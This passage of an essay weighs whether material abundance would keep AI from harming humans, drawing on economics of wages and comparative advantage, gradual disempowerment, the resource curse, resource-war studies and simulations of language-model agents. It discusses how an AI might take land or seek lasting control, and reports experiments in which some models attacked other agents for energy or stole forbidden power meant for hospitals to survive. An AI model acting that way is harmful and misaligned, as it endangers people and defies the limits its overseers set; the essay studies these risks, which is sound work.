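| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania does. Even so, both countries save time if Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

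If machines then make Freedonia a thousand times faster at both jobs, trade still helps Sylvania, but no more than before. Freedonia can still make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, so it will never trade more than 2.25 buns for one. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, so an hour's work gets at most 2.25 buns, compared with the 1.5 that the Sylvanian could bake alone. If people can't live on that, comparative advantage does not help them, however rich Freedonia gets.

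The theory implies only that trade will leave Sylvanians no worse off than working alone, and they need land, ovens and fuel to work alone. If Freedonian companies outbid them for these, they may no longer be able to feed themselves, with or without trade.

The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't compare trade with robbery. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save five by taking Sylvania's land, after subtracting losses from the fight, it would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky makes this point about Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Horses kept their comparative advantage when cars arrived, but their work often no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

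*AGI & War*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that automation makes robbery more attractive. Today most of a country's income comes from its people's work, which a conqueror can't easily steal and may destroy by fighting. Once machines do the work, people live off their property, which an invader can seize and run with its own machines. Material abundance would make the property less tempting to steal, but it would not make the owners valuable trading partners again.

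### Wages and the price of land

Matthew Barnett, who expects even misaligned AIs to prefer trade to war, does not expect trade to keep human wages high. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can replace human workers in every job. He uses a fuller version of the growth equation given earlier:

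output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

L is labor, including the work of AIs, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is again technology. W is land, or anything else that investment cannot expand. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

Suppose a (labor) is 0.6, b (capital) is 0.3 and c (land) is 0.1, and AIs multiply the supply of labor by 1,000. If nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 percent of their old level, because too many workers share the same factories. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages still fall by half, because everyone shares the same land. Technology would have to double to bring wages back to their old level.

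Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to raise wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He estimates that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

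In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the shortage of survivors pushes wages back up. With AGI, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI. At Bangladesh's population density, each person has about 770 square meters of land. At the 20 watts per square meter assumed earlier, solar panels on that land would supply about 15 kilowatts, enough for around ten Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling. A person who rented the land to grow food might have to outbid an AI that could earn money by running all ten chips.

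Barnett's long-run argument depends on scarcity. In his model, wages would not fall if land and energy grew as fast as labor and capital. Material abundance would therefore protect workers from the harm that abundant AI alone would cause them. But fast growth could use up that abundance within decades.

People without an income could also go hungry before then. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk posted on LessWrong, the economist Anton Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer, because even cheap resources have prices.

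### Why human jobs need scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) argued that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better. In his example, the same amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

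This works only if there isn't enough compute for both jobs. Suppose companies can supply as much compute as anyone wants, at $50 for the same amount. A patient can then get $1,000 worth of care from an AI for $50. If five appointments with the human are worth one with the AI, the human can charge at most $10 for each.

Smith anticipates this objection and answers that no amount of physical abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, which would push up the price of using it for anything else. He is right that humans would always have a comparative advantage in something. But the doctor's pay depends on the price of compute, and growing demand keeps that price high only if supply doesn't catch up. When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that his argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't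 apply to humans. He suggested either a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centers can use.

The reassurance from trade therefore conflicts with the reassurance from abundance. Expensive compute protects human jobs, but it also gives an AI more reason to take what humans have. Smith's restrictions would stop AI companies from outbidding people for land and energy, but an ambitious AI would then be short of both and have a reason to overturn the law.

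The conflict is less severe if people mainly want things that AI can make cheap. If pay and the price of compute fall together, the doctor who earns $10 can still buy a fifth of an hour of the AI's time, the same as before. More generally, Restrepo proves that total wages in the compute-driven economy described earlier never fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. This is because people could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before.

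The proof fails if production also needs land or other finite resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand supplies of energy and usable land.

Even where wages hold up, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. If replacing one person takes 10^18 of these operations a second, all 8.3 billion people would add less than one part in 10^26 to that capacity. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in the world he models, the same loss would barely affect it.

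### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their future if they are no longer needed, even if no AI seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems depend on people. Strikes achieve little if nobody needs the workers. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

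Suppose a freight company requires a manager to approve every contract, while its rival lets an AI decide in seconds and charges less. The first company must copy its rival or lose customers. Each AI does what its owner asked, but after some years the managers may no longer understand the business well enough to overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so fewer people could take the decisions back. Cheap compute speeds this up by making AI better value for more decisions.

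Humans could be disempowered in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people direct a shrinking part of the economy, though they may be richer than ever. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get basic necessities, partly because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Material abundance would help against absolute disempowerment, but it would do little against relative disempowerment and might make people slower to notice it.

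Governments could change in a similar way. They depend on citizens for taxes and on human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders such as firing on a crowd. Machines that replaced them might not refuse, and could make an uprising nearly impossible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in culture. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but AIs could keep spreading it after the humans were gone.

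If the economy stopped serving people, a healthy government might correct it, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause major political conflict well before AI could replace most workers.

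This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss reasons people might fail to organize, such as the growing political influence of companies that profit from AI, but say much less about how people might succeed. They would have to organize early, because strikes and mass refusals work only while employers and governments still need people.

### Governments that do not need taxpayers

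In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a government funded by AI to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxing its people's work. They argue that governments and companies invest in people either because they profit from it or because people can threaten their power. A government that sells oil gains much less from good schools than one that taxes wages.

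Some rentier states treat their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in countries like Oman provide generous welfare because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to remove that fear.

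In this scenario, the people who control AI neglect everyone else. Most people would be disempowered, though humanity as a whole would not be as long as some humans were still in charge. Those humans could later lose control to the AIs they relied on.

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2015) reports that most studies find that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. A statistical summary of 29 studies found that oil wealth has a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic.

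The best-known challenge is Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may have oil and a dictator without one causing the other, for example if its history made it authoritarian long before it produced oil. To allow for differences between countries' histories, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy.

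Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but that after 1980 other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers. The likely reason is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. This suggests that oil harms democracy when rulers collect the money, so AI's effect on democracy may also depend on who collects its profits.

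The evidence is weaker for countries that are already democratic. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, some find no benefit, and a few find that the effect depends on how rich and well governed the country is. Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil, now has a national fund worth over $300,000 per citizen.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse weaker or stronger. Oil brings in large profits because cheap deposits are limited, whereas competition among many sellers of AI could push its price down to cost and leave much less for a government or company to capture. Abundance would then weaken the curse. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state run by AI might not need people or have to prepare for its main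 resource running out.

### Shares, votes and goodwill

People who cannot live on wages might live on investments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have other sources of income. Many people own almost nothing today, so this would require spreading ownership or sharing the returns. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

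Owning capital would not necessarily keep humans in control. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all capital and AIs own the rest, and all of it earns 30 percent a year. AIs reinvest everything, while humans spend a fifth of their return, so human wealth grows 24 percent a year. After 50 years humans are about 47,000 times richer, but their share of all capital has fallen to 46 percent. After 100 years it is 7 percent. Laws that stopped AIs from owning capital would prevent this decline, if humans could still enforce them.

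A citizen who produces nothing would still have the same vote as the owner of a data center, and voters could tax AI companies, limit their use of land or require human approval of important decisions. Elections may therefore be the best protection for people whose work is no longer needed. But governments obey election results partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would otherwise stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to write and interpret laws, so voters might elect leaders who no longer make the real decisions. Norway's experience does not show whether democracy would survive these changes, because the country still needs Norwegians to run it.

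In *The Intelligence Curse*, a summary of the series of the same name, Drago and Laine propose developing technologies that keep people economically relevant. This would preserve the bargaining power that comes with being needed. The plan would become harder to sustain once an AI alone could do better than a human with an AI's help.

An AI that valued humans for their own sake would not need them to be useful, but it could care about their welfare without caring whether they were in charge. Suppose such an AI drafts a city's budget so well that the council accepts more of its proposals every year. Residents become healthier and happier, but eventually nobody on the council can write a budget without it. An AI that also valued self-government might leave some choices to the council and teach its members how to make them. The city would then probably grow more slowly than its neighbors. Abundance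 could make slower growth easier to accept, provided the neighbors did not use their lead against the city.

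## Whether plenty has brought peace among humans

History offers a rough test of the abundance argument. The world now produces more than ten times as much per person as it did in 1820. If people attacked and dominated each other mainly because of scarcity, they should now do so much less. In some ways they do, since rich states seldom seize land any more and civil wars mostly break out in poor countries. But rich states still fight over other things, and new wealth has sometimes set off violence.

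### Hunger and the fear of it

Ember and Ember (1992), in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, found that war was most frequent where natural disasters could destroy the food supply without warning, rather than in the hungriest societies. This suggests that people don't fight mainly because they lack things.

Their later review, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), explains how they tested this. They started with 186 mostly preindustrial societies, from bands of hunter-gatherers to farming states. Two coders independently used ethnographers' descriptions to rate how often each society fought and whether droughts, floods or pests threatened its food over a 25-year period. The Embers excluded societies that outside powers had forced to stop fighting. More than 70 percent of the others went to war every year.

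The threat of disaster predicted war better than any other factor tested. The next best predictor, about half as strong, was how far parents taught children to mistrust others, for example by warning them about witches. Together the two factors accounted for half of the variation in how often societies fought, and for two-thirds of it among societies without a state.

Regular shortages, such as a few hungry months every year, did not significantly predict war once the Embers took other factors into account. Societies that remembered disasters but had suffered none in the 25 years fought about as often as those that had. The winners of wars almost always took land or other resources, even when they had no shortages at the time. The Embers conclude that people fought mainly to protect themselves against future shortages they could not predict.

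Wars do not cause droughts, so this evidence is better than most correlations. But it can't show why the warriors fought, and some victors may have taken land just because they could. Carol Ember later described a follow-up study of about 40 cultures in eastern Africa, in which unpredictable food supplies again went with frequent war. The results were mixed on whether such societies took more from their enemies, and most of the relationships ran in opposite directions in societies with and without a state.

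The Embers suggest that disasters predict war less well among states because a state can move food from areas with a surplus to areas that are short. But states can still fear losing other supplies. In 1941 the world had plenty of oil, and Japan bought most of its supply from the United States. When the Americans cut off sales that summer, Japan went to war and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

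A low price would not remove this motive from an AI that expected energy to run short in forty years, but a secure supply might. The Embers recommend that countries promise each other disaster relief in advance, so that nobody has to fight for protection. Humans could likewise guarantee an AI a share of future energy, but this would work only if the AI believed them.

### Wealth that others can take

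A country's abundant resources can tempt its neighbors to take them. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, tested this by looking at where countries' oil lies. An army can seize an oil field just across the border more easily than one far inland, so if neighbors fight over oil, they should fight more when it is near the border.

The 2013 draft of *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* covers 606 pairs of countries between 1946 and 2008. The countries in each pair shared a border or lay within 400 miles of each other by sea. The table gives the estimated chance that two otherwise average countries used force against each other in a given year.

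| Where the oil is | Chance of conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One has oil, very far from the border | about the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

The study compares each country's relations with its different neighbors, so the result does not simply reflect some countries being more warlike than others. The pattern also held where oil was discovered only after the border had been settled. Countries with oil were less likely to start a conflict, while their neighbors were more likely to want the border changed. But most of these conflicts were clashes, and full-scale wars made up only 0.4 percent of the observations, so the study is better evidence about the temptation to use force than about conquest.

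Pairs of countries with oil in similar positions were nearly as peaceful as pairs without oil. This fits the weaker version of the abundance argument, in which an AI leaves humans alone because it has its own supplies. During the transition, though, an AI without its own power stations would be more like a country whose neighbor has all the oil.

Wealth can also affect violence within a country. *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict* (2013), by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, examines Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Falling coffee prices increased violence in coffee-growing areas, while rising oil prices increased it in oil-producing areas. The paper's 2008 draft used records from about 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Fighting in any one Colombian town could not have much effect on the world price of coffee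 or oil, so the price changes work somewhat like an experiment.

According to the draft, the price of coffee fell 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. This increased guerrilla attacks by 4 percent, paramilitary attacks by 7 percent and casualties by 6 percent in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew none. The price of oil rose 137 percent between 1998 and 2005. This increased paramilitary attacks by 13 percent in the average oil-producing municipality and by 27 percent in places that oil pipelines crossed.

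Coffee takes many workers to grow, so when its price fell, rural wages fell too, and armed groups could recruit more cheaply. Oil takes few workers to produce but brings local governments a lot of revenue, which armed groups could steal. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern as for coffee in sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and the same pattern as for oil in coal and gold.

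They explain the difference with a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which people can either work or rob. People switch between the two until both pay the same:

(S / R) × total output = (1 − S) × wage.

R is the number of robbers and S is the share of everyone's income that they steal. The left side is what each robber gets, and the right side is what each worker has left. Suppose 100 people could each earn $100 a day, owners of capital earn $5,000 a day in total, and the robbers' share is 2 percent times the square root of their number. Nine people then become robbers. They steal 6 percent of all income, so each gets $94 a day, the same amount each worker keeps.

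The number of robbers rises to 16 if only capital income doubles, falls to about 6 if only wages double, and stays at 9 if both double. In this model, growth reduces robbery only if it raises honest pay faster than it raises the amount there is to steal. Likewise, abundance did not restrain the AI with linear wants when it raised the value of peace and takeover in the same proportion. By the same logic, human violence could rise in an AI economy if wages fall while the owners of compute get rich.

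The effect of wages on violence may depend on which group is recruiting. Nelson (2023) compared two Colombian rebel groups and found that lower coffee income increased violence by only the stronger group.

Studies that compare whole countries are harder to interpret. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler analyzed 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. They estimated that an otherwise average country had about a 1 percent chance of a civil war starting within five years if it exported no raw materials, and a 22 percent chance if such exports were worth about a third of its economy. They argued that rebels could pay for a war by extorting money from exporters.

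In *Natural resources and violent conflict* (2009), Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected that the share of raw materials in an economy measures dependence on resources, not abundance. Suppose a country exports $2 billion of copper, equal to 20 percent of its $10 billion economy. If the threat of war drives away factories and tourists and the economy shrinks to $7 billion, the same copper equals 29 percent. The country looks more dependent on resources because of the conflict. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that war increased dependence, not the reverse, and that countries with more resources in the ground had fewer civil wars.

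Their measure of abundance has a similar weakness. In *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke (2010) pointed out that the World Bank calculated the value of underground resources largely from current income, which war also reduces. Oil discoveries avoid part of this problem because their timing depends a good deal on luck. In *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels (2014) estimated that a giant discovery raised the likelihood of internal conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest effects in countries that had recently had conflicts or coups. In *Oil and Conflict*, however, Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui (2013) found little effect of oil on civil war once they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

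The strongest evidence for the Colombian pattern comes from *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021), in which Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin pooled estimates from 46 natural experiments. Changes in commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, but higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced it, while higher oil prices increased it.

### Whether rich states fight less

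Wealth seems to change what states fight about. Studies up to the early 1990s found no clear link between a country's income and how often it fought other countries, perhaps because wealth has two opposite effects. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, recounts later work by Charles Boehmer and David Sobek, who found that countries of middling wealth get into the most disputes. Poor states can't afford to send armies far, and rich ones have less to gain.

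*The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) makes the best-known case that wealth brings peace. It examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and found that economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign-policy interests were all associated with fewer armed disputes. Once Gartzke accounted for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to make disputes less likely, although many political scientists regard peace between democracies as one of the firmest findings in their field.

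Allan Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, reanalyzed the data and found that peace between democracies still held after corrections to the statistical model. Other studies find that it holds only between rich democracies. Most rich countries of the period were also democracies, and many were allies of the United States, so it is hard to tell how much wealth, democracy and these alliances each contributed to peace. Peace can also encourage investment and trade, so part of the link may come from peace making countries richer.

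Gartzke's 2023 paper studies how many soldiers die in conflicts. He divides what states want into resources and policies. Any ally would have reduced Iraq's share of Kuwait's oil in 1991, and Iraq fought alone. The United States wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait, an aim it could share with 33 other countries without gaining less. Gartzke argues that as countries get richer, they fight less over resources and more over policies, often far from home. In three conflict datasets, he finds that richer countries' conflicts cause fewer battle deaths on both sides. Better protection for their own troops could not explain the fewer deaths among their opponents.

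His explanation for why rich states don't conquer is only partly reassuring about AI. Raw materials have tended to become cheaper compared with other goods, so there is less to gain by seizing them, and the same would be true for an AI with cheap energy. But his explanation also depends on workers in rich countries being too expensive to use in the large numbers an occupation requires, which would not hold back an AI with cheap robots.

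Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless invader can still profit from occupying an industrial country. Occupied France paid Germany more than a third of its output each year from 1941 to 1943. Most people in occupied countries kept working, even though a modern economy depends on skilled people who might refuse to.

Trade has mixed effects as well. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that, between 1950 and 2000, two countries that traded heavily with each other were less likely to fight. But a country that traded with many others was more likely to fight any one of them, because it had less to lose by breaking off relations. Abundance could similarly give an AI many sources of supply, so that it would lose little by falling out with humans.

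Even the long absence of war between great powers since 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks. Very large wars are rare enough that long gaps between them can occur by chance. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) analyzed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and estimated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the record clearly showed that the underlying risk had changed.

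### Wars that plenty did not prevent

Germany in 1914 had much to lose by fighting. It made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and its economy was growing. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes reportedly said in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. But Russia was expanding its army and railways and expected to finish by 1917. According to the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, the army chief Helmuth von Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

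Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia's growing military strength contributed to the First World War. Goldstein cites the war as a possible preventive war, meaning an attack by a side that expects to become relatively weaker. If so, growing wealth made war more likely, because Russia's economic growth helped pay for the army that alarmed Germany.

Goldstein also mentions Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant only to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. Israel took no land or oil and left Iraq's government in place. But Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons program. An AI that destroyed a dangerous laboratory might likewise find that humans built another, which would give it a reason to seek more lasting control.

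The United States was the richest country in the world when it sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. That March, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, put rough percentages on American aims in a memo. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a protector, 20 percent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. His list included no resources, though President Eisenhower had mentioned Indochina's tin and tungsten in 1953. The war killed about 58,000 Americans and well over a million Vietnamese.

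European settlement of North America is a harder case for the abundance argument, because the stronger side kept taking land as it grew richer. Output per person in the United States roughly tripled between 1820 and 1900. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell et al., 2021) estimates that Indigenous peoples lost almost 99 percent of their land in what is now the contiguous United States.

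Judged by price, land in the United States was already abundant. From 1820 the federal government sold it for as little as $1.25 an acre, about one or two days' pay for a laborer, and in 1830 the country had fewer than three people per square kilometer. But land was cheap partly because the government kept acquiring it from Native peoples. Settlers also wanted particular places, such as the Cherokees' cotton land in Georgia, and then the gold found there in 1829.

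The Cherokees had a written constitution, farms and a newspaper, and they took their case to court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but soldiers still forced most of them west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 out of about 16,000 died. Law protects a weaker group only if someone with power is willing to enforce it, which is a problem for proposals to rely on a shared legal system with AIs.

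Relations between Europeans and Native Americans had often been better when they needed each other. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how the two groups traded, intermarried and formed alliances in the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815 because neither could impose its will on the other. After the War of 1812, the Americans no longer needed Native peoples as allies or feared that Britain would support them, and these relations broke down.

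How much people stood to lose by fighting mattered too. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, argue that settlers mostly bargained for land when they had to do the fighting themselves. Battles became more common once a taxpayer-funded standing army fought for them. An AI with robot soldiers might have even less to lose by fighting.

### Restraint during a nuclear monopoly

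Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and produced roughly half the world's manufactured goods. American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb too. Such a shift in power can make a preventive attack attractive, and some Americans called for one, but the government never launched it. President Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

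Moral objections were only part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. It had just 13 or so atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans but also expressed doubt that it would make the Soviet Union surrender. American intelligence had expected the country's nuclear monopoly to last several years longer than it did, which made an attack seem less urgent.

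The case shows that a rich state can accept the rise of a dangerous rival, but wealth may not have been the reason. The United States might also have acted differently if it could have won quickly and with near certainty, as a superintelligence might be able to.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Humans care about status, but an AI might not. If McNaughton's percentages were right, the United States fought in Vietnam mostly to protect its reputation. An AI that didn't care about its standing could avoid such wars, though it might still want a reputation for carrying out its threats. Fear of a rival's growing strength depends less on human psychology. In Fearon's model, such fear can lead to war between any two agents that care about the future and can't make binding promises.

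Human conquerors have also depended on other humans, often including the people they conquered. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. In the 1930s, fewer than 200,000 Britons governed more than 300 million Indians, with the help of Indian soldiers, clerks and police. These allies and employees could bargain, resist or change sides. An AI that could run its own factories and armies would not need human help of this kind.

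The gap in ability between Europeans and Native peoples in North America was also much smaller than the one people fear between superintelligence and humans. Europeans had more people, better weapons and stronger states, and epidemics had killed many of their opponents. But Native peoples could learn to use guns, understand treaties and argue in court. They sometimes won battles and often made conquest expensive.

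No society has ever had energy at close to zero cost. The nearest example is artificial light. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and that the average person used about 6,500 times as much. Countries don't go to war over lighting, but people who have all the light they want still compete for land, influence and safety.

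Humans also developed their customs for avoiding and limiting wars in a world where power usually shifts over years or decades. In 1914, Germany expected Russia to need about three more years to finish rearming. An AI that could improve greatly within weeks would leave much less time to negotiate.

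## How AI agents behave when resources are scarce or plentiful

Unlike historians, experimenters can rerun the same conflict with more food. Since 2025, several research groups have let language models control characters in simulated worlds where energy is scarce, and counted how often the characters rob or kill each other. Most of these groups focused on scarcity and barely studied abundance, or changed other conditions along with the energy supply.

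### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30×30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stand still. It gains 50 from a piece of food and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can message their neighbors, share energy with them, or kill them and take their energy. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that killing another agent was a way to get its energy.

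In the harshest trial, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each in a world with no food. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. Three other OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models never attacked. One of these, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 percent of runs, although this could hasten its own death.

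Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. According to the paper's table of results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell to zero, but the paper's text describes the opposite.

These percentages rest on very few runs. All of them are multiples of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing also match exactly six runs per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six runs with the first wording and one of six with the second. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. Six runs without an attack are also weak evidence that a model is peaceful, since a model that attacked in a quarter of such situations would have an 18 percent chance of not attacking in any of six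 runs.

Some of the paper's evidence on abundance comes from a different experiment, in which agents with ample food multiplied and hardly any died. But Masumori and Ikegami disabled attacking and sharing in that experiment, and they ran it only with GPT-4o-mini, which never attacked even in the world without food. The two experiments therefore can't show that abundance makes agents peaceful.

The longer runs of 1,000 steps are more informative because food grew back and agents could both share and attack. GPT-4o shared a lot but still attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, mostly when it was sharing less. Violence continued where food was available, though hunger may not have been the reason. Agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them, so places in the population were limited however much food there was.

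In a version with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and had reached the limit on reproduction, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Only GPT-4.1-mini acted as if it could have enough, although GPT-4o's exploring may be a habit rather than a sign of an open-ended goal.

All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The later experiments used different rules as well as different models, so they extend this experiment rather than replicate it.

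### Changing the supply

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison because it changed the power supply and kept nearly everything else the same. Four copies of a model each lose one unit of power per turn, and each needs 12.5 units to last all 13 turns. They can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The instructions forbid using the grid because it powers hospitals and homes.

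In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units, and all four can survive if they divide the battery evenly. Agents in the middle version start with 15, which is already enough, and those in the plentiful version start with 30. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of eleven models ten times at each level. The table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents together took power from the grid.

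| Model | Scarce (10 units each) | Enough (15 each) | Plentiful (30 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average of all eleven models | 14.4 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

Abundant resources reduced theft by about a fifth on average, but the choice of model mattered far more. The o4-mini agents that started with more than twice the power they could use still stole from the grid about 27 times a run. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never stole, even when power was scarce and fewer than half of them survived.

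For the three agents that stole the most, going from too little power to enough changed the amount they stole less than going from enough to far more than enough. This is odd, because power left over after the last turn has no use. Some of the theft probably happened because agents misjudged how much they needed. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent with 16 units called its supply "dangerously low", although it needed only about 9 to finish.

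A superintelligence wouldn't make this calculation error, so abundance might restrain it more than it restrained these models. But most agents outside a game don't know when their needs will end, so a larger reserve is always of some use to them, as it was to the societies in the Embers' study that fought over shortages they could not predict.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried changing what the agents seemed to care about. They told an agent after each theft that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right, and after it cooperated that it felt satisfied. When power was scarce, these messages cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's thefts from 36.0 to 8.2 per run. Plentiful power without the messages cut them only to 24.7. The messages are close to instructions, so this isn't a pure test of motives, but the result fits Christiano's view that an AI's treatment of humans would depend on whether it cared about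 them at all.

Every agent in this simulation was told to survive, and the forbidden action was labeled as harming humans. An AI with a different task might respond differently to both scarcity and abundance.

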